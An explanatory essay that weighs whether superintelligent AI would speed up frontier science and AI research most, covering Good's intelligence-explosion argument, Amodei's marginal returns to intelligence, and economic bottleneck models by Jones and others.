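# Would superintelligent AI matter most for frontier science and engineering, including AI research?

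## The claim, its origin and why it matters

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Many of those who expect someone to build it think it would matter most on frontier problems in science and engineering, which no one has yet solved and existing methods do not settle. They reason that greater ability adds little to routine work, which competent people already get right, but may be exactly what is missing on an unsolved problem. They often put AI research first, because a better AI researcher could build a better AI.

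This view combines three claims. The frontier claim is that greater intelligence helps more with frontier problems than with other work. The AI-research claim is that it helps AI research more than most fields. The feedback claim is that the gains in AI research compound, because each improved AI is then used to improve AI further.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. If AI research were mostly routine engineering, such as writing and debugging code, AI could speed it up enormously without solving a single frontier problem. If mathematics gained far more than AI research did, because mathematicians can work without a laboratory or large numbers of chips, that would fit the frontier claim and count somewhat against the AI-research claim. AI might also double the speed of AI research once without feedback producing a second doubling, because each improvement is harder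 to find than the one before. A feedback loop could also, in principle, run away in a field where the first gain was modest, if every round of improvement made the next one larger.

### Good's argument and Amodei's question

The idea of feedback goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician and colleague of Alan Turing. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than any person and could design machines better than itself, which would be better designers still. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" and that human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be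 the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good defined the machine as better than people at everything intellectual, so it follows that it would be better at designing machines. An intelligence explosion doesn't follow from the definition, because each redesign might add less than the one before. If the first adds ten points to some measure of ability, the next five, and the next two and a half, the machines keep improving forever but never gain a full twenty points. Good assumed that greater intelligence would keep producing large enough improvements in machine design, however capable the machines had already become. He may have been right, but he gave no argument for it, and much of the modern dispute is about this assumption. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and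 Tom Davidson, 2025) frames it as whether the returns to software research are greater or less than one.

Good came closest to defending it in a remark about cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. Going from an ordinary mind to one beyond every genius is a very large gain for double the budget, and he gave no calculation to support it.

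Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, probably around a very large artificial neural network that would learn from reward and punishment. He got the date wrong, though his guess about the design was much closer. That is a good reason to judge the logic of the feedback claim separately from any timetable.

He said much less about the frontier claim, and did not compare fields or ask where extra intelligence would do the most good. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave that question its modern form in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), using an idea from economics. Economists ask how much an extra unit of labour or capital adds to output, and the answer depends on what else is in short supply. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei asked the same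 about intelligence: "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" The marginal returns to intelligence at a task are how much more someone would achieve at it if they were somewhat more intelligent. Amodei expected these returns to vary a lot between fields, because slow experiments, missing data or the laws of physics may limit progress instead.

In these terms, the frontier claim is that the marginal returns to intelligence are higher on frontier problems than elsewhere, and the AI-research claim is that they are higher in AI research than in most fields. Good assumed that the returns in AI research do not fall too quickly as the researchers, human or artificial, get smarter. Amodei discussed the feedback loop only in a footnote. He thought AI would probably help create more powerful AI and would keep getting smarter quickly, but that other factors would eventually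 limit what this intelligence could accomplish. If so, the feedback claim could be true and still matter less to the rest of science than Good supposed.

### How AI models get better

Understanding what intelligence could add to AI research requires a rough idea of what the work involves. The leading AI systems are language models, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program shows the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* notes that models develop sophisticated abilities from this procedure alone.

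In one important method of further training, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training strengthens the patterns of text that led to correct answers. Eryk Salvaggio's sceptical essay *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) credits this method with many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics.

Progress in AI depends on computing power, data and research. A developer can use more chips or run them for longer, collect more or better text, or build more practice problems. Its researchers can also find a better algorithm, meaning a way of training or running the model that gets more ability out of the same chips and data. Nobody can reliably predict whether a change to an algorithm will help without testing it, so researchers try changes on small models and risk an expensive full-size training run only on the most promising ones.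 These experiments use research compute, the computing power available for trying things out, and there is never enough of it to test every idea.

*When AI Builds AI* (Helen Toner, Kendrea Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the people who do this work roughly into two professions. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code, monitor experiments for crashes, look for bugs and build the simulated environments in which models train. One employee of a leading AI company told the workshop that he was using AI to generate about a thousand such environments, far more than he could have made alone.

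Much of AI research, then, is not frontier work, and AI can be very useful there before it has an original idea. The field also suits AI because most of its experiments run on computers, many of them produce a score, and the people who build the AI know best what it does well. These are reasons to believe the claim about AI research even if Good's loop never starts.

However, AI assistance speeds up research work without by itself supplying more chips or data, as the blogger Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*. If the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, Linch writes, they would not have had an atomic bomb in half the time. Chips and data may be bottlenecks, steps that limit the speed of the whole process however fast the other steps become. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies what researchers get done, while acceleration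 is the present rate of progress divided by an earlier rate. The two are easy to confuse, but bottlenecks can keep acceleration small even when uplift is large.

### Assistance, automation and a loop that sustains itself

AI assists research when it speeds up parts of the work while people decide what to do and check the results. Good foresaw this stage. He wrote that until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, the best intellectual feats might come from people and computers working in very close partnership, with the computer doing routine calculations quickly and accurately and the person supplying imagination.

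AI R&D automation goes further, with AI systems taking over research and development work that people used to do. In November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, reported in its *Technical primer* that AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, write and run code, repair research infrastructure and conduct experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The share of the work that AI does on its own is growing quickly. In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI did 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy.

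A loop sustains itself when the improvement from one round of research is enough to bring about the next without slowing down. Such a loop and full automation of research can each occur without the other. Toner and colleagues describe a "fizzle", in which AI does more and more of the research but each round yields too little to drive the next, so abilities level off early. They also describe the opposite case, in which progress becomes very rapid but people remain central to it, because researchers keep discovering that the next advance needs a new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make.

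Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for different stages in the automation of AI research, so they often misunderstand one another. The AI Security Institute notes that the term often means full automation, with no people needed. Linch says the world is already in its "early-to-middle stages". For testing the feedback claim, it is more useful to choose a definition between these two and define recursive self-improvement as AI systems producing better AI systems, which are in turn better at producing the next ones. An intelligence explosion is then the special case in which each round of progress comes faster than the last.

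The case for an intelligence explosion has also changed since 1965, when Good relied on the brilliance of a single machine. GovAI puts more weight on the number of researchers, arguing that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because AI systems can run as many parallel copies. On this argument, the loop of AI improving AI might run even if greater intelligence helped only a little, as long as having more researchers helped a lot and there was enough computing power for them and their experiments.

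Salvaggio's objection applies to both versions. Current training works best where a program can check the answer, as it can with much code. Progress there does not imply progress in the other abilities that research needs, such as recognizing that an approach has failed and starting again. Good avoided this problem by defining his machine as one that surpassed people at everything. Real systems improve unevenly, and whichever necessary ability improves most slowly may limit what they can do in research.

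### Why the answer matters for catastrophic risk

Faster AI research could raise the risk of catastrophe, mainly by leaving less time to prepare. It could bring forward abilities that help with cyber attacks or biological weapons, and the AI Security Institute warns that this could happen faster than people can measure those abilities and test safeguards. Toner and colleagues point out that people would also understand less of a research process that AI mostly ran. Anthropic's safety policy treats the pace of progress itself as a warning sign if it reaches twice the fastest earlier sustained rate and AI is plausibly the cause, as Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

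*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that capability growing faster than control does not by itself show that catastrophe will follow, because existing safeguards may have margin to spare. The speed-up could also help people protect themselves. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) argues for faster development of the AI tools that would help people meet these dangers. Safety research could also gain from the automation of AI research, because it uses many of the same methods.

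### What different kinds of evidence could show

No one has yet used a superintelligence, so the evidence comes from weaker systems, human researchers and theory. Toner and colleagues also found at their workshop that people who expected rapid progress and people who expected a plateau could each explain away results that didn't fit their view. When AI struggles with a task, those who expect rapid progress blame poor software tools that will soon be fixed. When it masters one, those who expect a plateau reply that the task was easy to specify and check.

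Formal models can establish what would have to be true for better AI to speed up research, or for that speed-up to become self-reinforcing. Finding out whether those conditions hold requires measurement. Economic and publication data cover whole fields over decades, and can show how discovery changed as the number of researchers grew. But the added researchers had ordinary human intelligence, so the data are better evidence about the effect of more researchers than about the effect of greater intelligence.

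Controlled tests come closer to establishing cause, because they compare AI with skilled people on the same task, or people working on it with and without AI. Their weakness is that they are less realistic. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark (standard test) for coming up with research ideas or directing a research programme, the parts of AI research where intelligence might matter most.

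A single discovery can prove that AI can solve a frontier problem. But successes get most of the publicity, so one discovery isn't enough to tell how many attempts failed, or whether AI helps more with frontier problems than with ordinary work.

Records from inside AI companies describe real research where feedback would appear first. They bear most directly on whether AI progress is accelerating, though computing power has also been growing and may account for part of any change. The companies also decide what outsiders see. When the evaluator METR estimated how much AI had sped up progress at Anthropic, the company redacted the evidence METR found most useful, Salvaggio reports. Surveys and forecasts can cover questions nobody has measured, such as which stage of the work now holds up the rest. But they record what people believe, and Toner and colleagues caution that even researchers'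 impressions of their own field are sometimes misleading.

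## Arguments that hard, new problems gain most from greater intelligence

In *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay written soon after GPT-4 appeared, Steve Newman thinks superintelligent AI might have its greatest impact on "complex, difficult, novel problems" at the frontier of science and engineering, "notably including AI research". A complex project breaks into layers of smaller tasks, so differences in skill multiply. For example, a plan with twice as many steps, each taking twice as long, takes four times as long. On a difficult task, a weaker worker struggles to find one solution, while a stronger one finds several and picks the best. On a novel problem, there is no earlier answer to copy.

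The claim that hard, new problems gain most from greater intelligence is plausible, but it doesn't distinguish between how likely someone is to succeed, how fast they work and how much the result is worth. Frontier problems don't gain the most on every one of these measures.

### Saturation and thresholds

Greater intelligence adds less and less to routine work, which leaves little room for improvement. A competent bookkeeper already adds up a column of figures correctly almost every time, so a genius can't do much better.

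Some problems can't be solved below a certain level of ability, no matter how much effort goes into them. Newman illustrates this with an old puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles per hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15 miles per hour until they meet. How far does the fly travel? Someone who notices that the cyclists meet after an hour can answer "15 miles" almost at once. Adding up the fly's trips one by one means summing an infinite series, which someone without the right mathematics may never finish.

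A single curve can illustrate both ideas. Suppose that a task has difficulty d, that whoever attempts it has ability a on the same scale, and that the chance of success is 1/(1+e^(d−a)), where e is about 2.718. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty. It flattens out towards 100% on easier tasks and towards zero on harder ones. Raising ability by 3 has these effects:

| Task | Difficulty | Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
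|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | a − 4 | 98.2% | 99.9% | 1.7 |
| Just out of reach | a + 3 | 4.7% | 50% | 45.3 |
| Very hard | a + 10 | 0.005% | 0.09% | 0.09 |

The absolute gain in the chance of success is largest for problems just past the present frontier, not for the hardest ones. It peaks at a difficulty of a + 1.5, halfway between the old ability and the new, where the chance of success rises from 18% to 82%. Success on the very hard task becomes about twenty times more likely but remains very unlikely.

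If ability rises by 13 instead of 3, the chance of solving the very hard task rises from 0.005% to 95%. Superintelligence would be a big step by definition, so it could make problems that look hopeless now solvable. A modest improvement, such as the step from one AI model to the next, should help mostly with problems that good researchers can almost solve already.

People who measure AI use curves of this kind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted one to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and let its steepness vary between benchmarks. They point out that the early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. The gain is again largest in the middle for robots, where *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) reports that doubling a system's capability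 adds 17 points to an expected score of 50%, but only 8 to a score of 10% and 5 to a score of 90%.

But in both cases the researchers chose an S-shaped curve before fitting it, so the curves are weak evidence about problems far beyond the frontier. Ho and colleagues are least certain about the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks, because most models' scores on them fall on the flat part of the curve. They also accept that a single number can't fully describe a model's abilities. A frontier problem might depend on one particular ability that improves little as models get better overall.

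The same arithmetic also gives a reason to doubt the frontier claim. Imagine a project of 100 easy steps, all of which must succeed, each with an independent 98.2% chance. The whole project succeeds only 16% of the time. Raise ability by 3 and it succeeds 91% of the time, a gain of 75 points, which is more than any single task can gain from the same step. Nothing in the project is new. Newman's point about complexity therefore supports a large payoff from long stretches of ordinary work at least as well as it supports one from frontier problems. (Real teams catch and repair many errors along the way, so they start from better odds and have less to gain.)

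Repeated attempts help the very hard task in a similar way. If someone can check the answers and the attempts are independent, a thousand tries succeed about 4% of the time at the old ability and 60% at the new one. AI is well suited to this because it can make many attempts at once. But assuming independence is optimistic. If all thousand solvers lack the same necessary idea, they all fail, and extra attempts don't help. The curve leaves out such strict thresholds, because it never quite reaches zero.

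### One mind for many specialties

Frontier problems are hard partly because people have to learn so much before starting on them. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of inventors must study for longer or specialize more narrowly. Longer study leaves fewer years for inventing, and narrow specialists depend on teams. His example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip. Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did, according to the account Jones quotes.

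US patent records fit this story. Jones found that, between 1975 and 1999, the average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33 and the age at first invention rose by about 0.66 years per decade. Solo inventors also became less likely to switch fields between patents, which he interprets as a 6% rise in specialization per decade. Patents that built on a larger tree of earlier patents had larger teams. The age figures are the least reliable because he found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and those inventors were not a random sample.

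An AI system with expertise in all these specialties could find connections that a team misses because no member knows both fields. Amodei expects this ability to be very valuable in biology, where he thinks scientists could make hundreds of discoveries if they were better at connecting what is already known.

*Against the Burden of Knowledge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the premise, arguing that new discoveries often replace old knowledge entirely, so later researchers may have less to learn. A commenter replied that only later scientists benefit from this, since whoever develops the new theory must also master the old one to explain why the new one is better. The reply seems right for frontier work, and Jones's data at least suggest that the burden has been growing on balance.

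A more serious difficulty is that knowledge and reasoning are different abilities. The burden of knowledge is a good reason to want a machine that has read everything, but such a machine may not think better than people do. The language models of 2023 already had wide knowledge, yet they made few if any important discoveries by joining distant fields. Breadth probably helps only with enough reasoning to use it. AI systems have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades, but we can't tell from a proof how much breadth contributed to it. A model also can't learn everything from text, because much of what organizations know is tacit, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

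### Solutions that everyone can use

A surgeon who operates slightly better helps her own patients, but if she invents a better operation, other surgeons can use it too. In Jones's model of the economy, every worker can use every idea, so an idea's value grows with the number of people who use it. A frontier problem could therefore be worth attempting even when success is unlikely. In the example above, an extra 3 units of ability would do more good on the very hard task than on the one just out of reach only if solving the very hard task were worth more than about 520 times as much as solving the other. Some discoveries may well be worth that much more than a typical research result.

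The value of a discoverer's contribution also depends on how soon someone else would have made the same discovery. If it would have taken another year, the world gains one year of use. Newman reports that physicists generally think somebody would eventually have found special relativity without Einstein, but that general relativity might have come much later. On that view, another Einstein would be most valuable on problems that nobody else is close to solving.

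This argument is about the value of solutions and gives no reason to think that intelligence is especially useful for finding them. It applies just as well to a routine improvement in software that a billion people use.

### Why AI research looks favourable

Most experiments in AI research run on computers, so researchers can repeat them far faster than most other scientists can repeat theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, a program that learned within hours to play chess better than any person by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. The cars also improved through repeated rounds of driving and collecting data, but this took over two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could expand each round. Amodei, who used to work in neuroscience, says it is much easier to experiment on an artificial neural network than on a real one, which often means cutting into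 an animal's brain. An AI researcher can copy a network, change one part and run both versions side by side.

AI researchers also learn quickly whether many of their changes worked. A small training run can produce a score in hours or days, whereas biologists may wait months for the results of an animal experiment and years for those of a human trial. Faster results give a clever researcher many more chances to use that cleverness.

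Mathematics needs no training runs, and a computer can check a formal proof, so it does at least as well as AI research on both counts. The case for putting AI research first therefore rests mostly on how widely its results can be used. A theorem can be just as hard to find as a better training method but have no use outside its own field. A better training method can improve every model that a developer trains with it, and those models can then help develop the next method, as well as help with mathematics and biology.

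However, a quick score can mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble real professional work. They note that GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but that this is very weak evidence of whether it could practise law. AI researchers have the same problem when they judge a new idea by a small model's benchmark scores. The idea may stop working in a larger model, or improve the score without making the model more useful.

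### Limits on what intelligence can add

The case so far has mostly treated ability as the thing in short supply. Amodei lists five factors that may limit progress instead.

The speed of the outside world limits research. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments must run in sequence because each depends on the last one's results. Data may also be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. In some intrinsically complex systems, tiny errors grow until prediction fails. If an error grows tenfold every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only three days.

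People also impose limits through laws, habits and clinical trial rules. Finally, physical law limits how densely a manufacturer can pack transistors on a chip and how little energy a computation can use.

The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), considers human and institutional limits more binding than Amodei does, so he expects slower progress. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* gives American health care and defence procurement as examples. People have had creative ideas for fixing both for decades, but the political will is missing. This partly supports the claim that intelligence matters most at the frontier, since extra intelligence seems to achieve little on these old problems. But the same limits also make success at the frontier less valuable, because a new cure still has to get through the health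 care system.

Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings Institution working paper, turn the idea of a limiting factor into a formula. They treat output Y as a combination of physical input P, such as machines and manual labour, and intelligence I:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1−τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here τ is the weight on the physical input, and ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, the inputs are complements, and output approaches a ceiling as intelligence grows unless the physical input grows too. If ρ is between zero and one, they are substitutes and there is no ceiling.

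The gain from greater intelligence depends heavily on ρ. With equal weights, a physical input fixed at 1, and ρ = −1, doubling intelligence from 1 to 2 raises output from 1 to 1.33. Increasing it a hundredfold raises output to 1.98, and output stays below 2 however much intelligence increases. With ρ = 1/2, the same hundredfold increase raises output to about 30.

Kording and Marinescu think complementarity is the realistic case. Smarter controllers help a car factory waste less, but its machines still have a top speed. For their main simulations, they take the value of ρ from research on labour and capital in manufacturing. That value is a reasonable starting point for the whole economy, but it is much less informative about a mathematics department, or about an AI company whose main physical input is chips.

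The ceiling also rises if intelligence improves the physical input. Kording and Marinescu expect this improvement to be slow compared with progress in computing. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, while they estimate that the price of having AI do a given task fell by half in six months.

Amodei himself replies that limits that hold in the short run often give way later, as intelligence "routes around" them. For example, biologists might learn to get from cells in a dish what they now get from live animals, and a treatment that works very well needs a smaller trial to prove it. In the terms of the Brookings model, using the dish makes ingenuity a better substitute for physical inputs. A LessWrong commenter goes further and asks how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks have no way around them. This is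 a fair challenge to the view that the limits are permanent, but it is weaker support for a prediction of rapid progress, because finding a way around them may itself take years of experiments.

Amodei's best evidence is historical. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He thinks a small number of such discoveries drive most progress in biology, that the same few people often make them, and that many began as cheap or neglected projects. To him, this suggests that talent was scarcer than money or equipment. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, giving 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He very much doubts it could give a century's progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.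 The missed opportunity in CRISPR is easy to pick out in hindsight, but at the time it was one of a great many bacterial curiosities, most of which led to nothing so useful.

Studies of gifted people could in principle show whether returns to intelligence flatten out at the top of the human range. Kording and Marinescu cite the Terman study, which followed children with IQs above 140. The children did reasonably well, but not all were highly successful, and the study had tested and rejected two future Nobel laureates because their scores were too low. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Agarwal and Gaule studied a more select group, teenagers who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a summary for the University of Bath, they report that each additional point out of 42 was associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations over a lifetime.

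The Olympiad result is more relevant to the frontier claim because it compares very able people's scores on a demanding test with how much research they later produced in the same field. At least in mathematics, ability still seems to matter among the most talented. However, the comparison isn't an experiment, and high scorers may also have gone to better universities. Circumstances clearly matter too, since participants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications than equally talented ones from rich countries. Neither study covers intelligence beyond the human range.

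Newman suspects that the returns to greater intelligence may run out not far above the level of talented humans, at least on open-ended problems. Computers outperform people by an astronomical factor at multiplication but by a much smaller one at chess. Perhaps the number of possibilities grows so fast on complex problems that even large increases in ability help little, and talented humans are already near the practical limit. He thinks it is too soon to tell. Two examples aren't enough to establish a trend, and we can't tell from the argument where the limit would be.

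The same uncertainty affects AI research, where hardware and routine work also limit what a cleverer researcher can add. Newman doesn't know whether a superintelligent AI would be three times as productive at AI development as people are, or a thousand times. The figure would be about three if progress comes from a steady series of small successes, each of which takes straightforward work and provides the information needed for the next. It could be a thousand if researchers routinely miss breakthroughs they could have found in data they already had. Deciding between these would require measuring how often researchers miss such breakthroughs, and how much more a better researcher gets out of the same number of chips.

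## A model of how far better AI could speed up research

Jones, the economist who described the burden of knowledge, turns Amodei's question about the marginal returns to intelligence into a formula in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). His model calculates how much faster a field would progress if AI became far better at part of its work. The result depends on what share of the research tasks AI does, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the slowest tasks limit overall progress.

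### Research as an average of tasks

Jones treats research as a large set of tasks. To develop a cancer drug, for example, scientists may identify a mutation, work out the shape of a protein, look for a compound that disrupts the process behind the disease, and test it in cells, animals and people. Machines do some of these tasks and people do the rest. The machines include AI, but also microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators.

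The rate of progress depends on an average of the output r at every task:

rate of progress = k × [average of r^θ]^(1/θ)

Here k stands for everything outside the tasks, such as how much the field already knows. The parameter θ (theta) sets the kind of average. The average is the ordinary mean when θ is 1, the geometric mean when θ is 0, and the harmonic mean when θ is −1. Low outputs count for more as θ falls. The harmonic mean correctly averages speeds over equal distances. Someone who drives 60 miles at 60 miles per hour and another 60 at 20 miles per hour averages 30 miles per hour, not the ordinary mean of 40, because the slow stretch takes three of the four hours.

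The result depends heavily on the type of average. Suppose output is 1 at every task, and AI then becomes a million times more productive at half of them. The ordinary mean rises to about 500,000 and the geometric mean to 1,000, but the harmonic mean stays just below 2. Kording and Marinescu's ceiling of 2 came from the same kind of average. Jones said in a talk transcribed in the San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026) that "bottlenecks kill infinities". He also allows for AI taking over tasks from people, which raises the ceiling.

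Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of correct answers. This average is a fair way to mark an exam, where 98% is an excellent score, but a high score may overstate how useful a system would be in research where one mistake ruins the project. A rocket design that is 98% correct, for example, could still fail if the error is in the engine.

Productivity in this model means output per dollar. A lab gives a task to a machine only if the machine gets more done per dollar than a person would. An AI that does the same work at a tenth of the price therefore counts as ten times as productive, just like one that does ten times as much work at the old price. The model covers both cheap, plentiful AI and brilliant AI, and treats them the same way.

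### Working through the numbers

In the main example, θ is −1, machines do half of the tasks, and they account for a third of spending. That third is close to the non-labour share of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, although Jones notes that much of this money pays for buildings and materials.

These assumptions imply that a unit of work costs a quarter as much on a machine task as on a human one, say $1 and $4. If θ is −1 and the lab divides its budget as well as it can, averaging the square roots of the task costs and squaring the result gives the cost of a unit of progress. Half the roots are 1 and half are 2, so the average is 1.5 and a unit of progress costs $2.25.

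If the machines become so productive at the tasks they already do that these tasks cost nothing, the human tasks still cost $4. The average root falls to 1 and a unit of progress costs $1, so the same budget buys progress 2.25 times as fast. This is the largest speedup better machines can give without taking over new tasks.

Even 2.25 is generous, because it assumes that microscopes and centrifuges improve without limit along with the AI. If AI does only half of the machine tasks and the other half still cost $1, research speeds up by a factor of 1.44. A speedup of that size across the economy would still matter a great deal. Jones calculates that raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, about the same factor, would make living standards 50 times today's after 150 years.

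Taking over human tasks has a much larger effect:

| Change | Human tasks that people keep | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited productivity at half of the existing machine tasks | 100% | 1.44 |
| Unlimited productivity at all existing machine tasks | 100% | 2.25 |
| The same, and AI takes over a quarter of human tasks | 75% | 4 |
| The same, and AI takes over half of human tasks | 50% | 9 |
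| The same, and AI takes over 90% of human tasks | 10% | 225 |

The general formula covers cases in which machine productivity rises by a finite factor λ (lambda) and people keep a fraction ρ (rho) of their tasks:

acceleration = [λ^(−b) × ((1 − ρ(1−γ))/γ) × s + ρ(1−s)]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ−1)

Here γ is the share of tasks that machines do at the start, and s is their initial share of spending. (Kording and Marinescu used ρ differently, for the ease of replacing one input with another, which is θ here.) Inside the brackets, the first term reflects the cost of machine tasks and the second the cost of human tasks. Raising λ shrinks only the first term, so AI has to take over work from people to shrink the second.

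Automating tasks without improving the machines also has a limited effect. If machines took over every human task at their present productivity, all the $4 tasks would become $1 tasks, and research would again go 2.25 times as fast. But once people keep no tasks, the speedup from better machines has no ceiling, and the total acceleration is 2.25 times λ. Machines 100 times as productive would then make research 225 times as fast.

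The model also gives the marginal returns to intelligence. A 1% rise in machine productivity speeds up research by s%, or a third of a percent in this example. This effect shrinks as the machines improve. Once they are 100 times as productive, without having taken over anything new, they account for less than 5% of spending, and a further 1% improvement speeds up research by only about a twentieth of a percent.

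### What a tenfold acceleration would take

Economic growth became roughly 10 to 20 times as fast with the industrial revolution as before 1700, so Jones uses a tenfold acceleration as his test of whether AI is "transformative". With θ at −1, AI cannot meet this test, however productive the machines are, until it has taken over slightly more than half of human research tasks. Beyond that point, the required productivity falls quickly as AI takes over more tasks. Machines must become about 100 times as productive if AI takes over 60% of the tasks, and about 10 times as productive if it takes over 80%.

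In this model, Amodei's guess of a tenfold speed-up in biology depends partly on how much of the work can be done on a computer. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI working at many times human speed. If θ is −1 and more than half of biologists' tasks have to happen outside a computer, the AIs can't make biology ten times faster through computer work alone. They might if they could also run laboratory robots, which would take over some of the tasks left to humans.

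The threshold depends on θ. When θ is −1/2, bottlenecks are weaker, and AI needs to take over only about 30% of human tasks before a tenfold acceleration becomes possible.

### Amdahl's law and the price of researchers

Gene Amdahl described this problem in computing in 1967. The parts of a program that nobody has improved limit how much faster the whole can run. If one step takes a third of a program's running time, making that step instantaneous still leaves the other two thirds, so the program runs 1.5 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, speeding up a fraction p of the running time by a factor of λ multiplies the overall speed by 1/((1−p) + p/λ). The law combines the speeds of the parts as a weighted harmonic mean, so it corresponds to θ = −1.

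But Jones's model gives 2.25 rather than 1.5 for the same one-third share, because when machine tasks become free, the lab can hire people with the third of its budget that it used to spend on machines. Spending on people then rises from two thirds of the budget to all of it, which is another factor of 1.5, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25.

This only works if the lab can hire 50% more researchers at the same wage. Jones takes wages as given because research and development is only around 3% of the economy. That seems reasonable for an ordinary laboratory, but less so for AI companies competing for a small pool of experienced researchers. If the number of researchers is fixed, the ceiling of 2.25 falls to 1.5 and the ceiling of 4 to about 2.7. The ceiling of 225 falls to 150, so in that case automation still has a far larger effect than hiring.

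### Fields heavy in thinking and fields heavy in experiments

Jones suggests that superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the tasks are cognitive, and much less in drug development or particle physics, where experiments make up more of the work. Two imaginary fields can illustrate this. In both, machines start out doing half the tasks, as before, and then become 100 times as productive. People keep 5% of their tasks in the field that is nearly all thinking and 70% in the one that is mostly experiment.

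The thinking-heavy field goes about 103 times as fast and the experiment-heavy field about 3.8 times. Going from 100 times to unlimited productivity would raise the thinking-heavy field's speedup to 900 times but the experiment-heavy field's only to 4.6, so greater intelligence keeps speeding up the first field long after it has almost stopped speeding up the second.

The figure of 3.8 again depends on all the laboratory equipment improving a hundredfold too. If half of the original machine tasks are done by equipment that doesn't improve, the acceleration is only about 2.3.

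The gap between the fields is large for any plausible strength of bottleneck, although the sizes of the accelerations change a lot:

| θ | Ceiling when people keep all their tasks | Thinking-heavy field, λ = 100 | Experiment-heavy field, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.8 | 62 | 2.9 |
| −1 | 2.25 | 103 | 3.8 |
| −1/2 | 3.4 | 192 | 5.7 |

Nobody has measured these shares for real fields. Jones proposes estimating them from benchmarks such as PaperBench, which splits the replication of AI papers into thousands of tasks that can be graded separately.

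The comparison only indirectly supports the claim that superintelligent AI would matter most at the frontier. The two fields differ because of the kind of work they involve, not the novelty of their problems. Work on an ordinary software project and on a famous open conjecture could both be nearly all thinking. In particle physics, the unsolved problems may be the ones that need the most equipment. If so, greater intelligence would help less at the frontier than with analyzing existing data.

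### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The best estimate of θ comes from a 2019 study in which Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones examined how inputs combine in science and invention. They analysed hundreds of scientific and technological fields separately. According to Jones, θ appeared to be below zero in every field and was about −1 in the median one.

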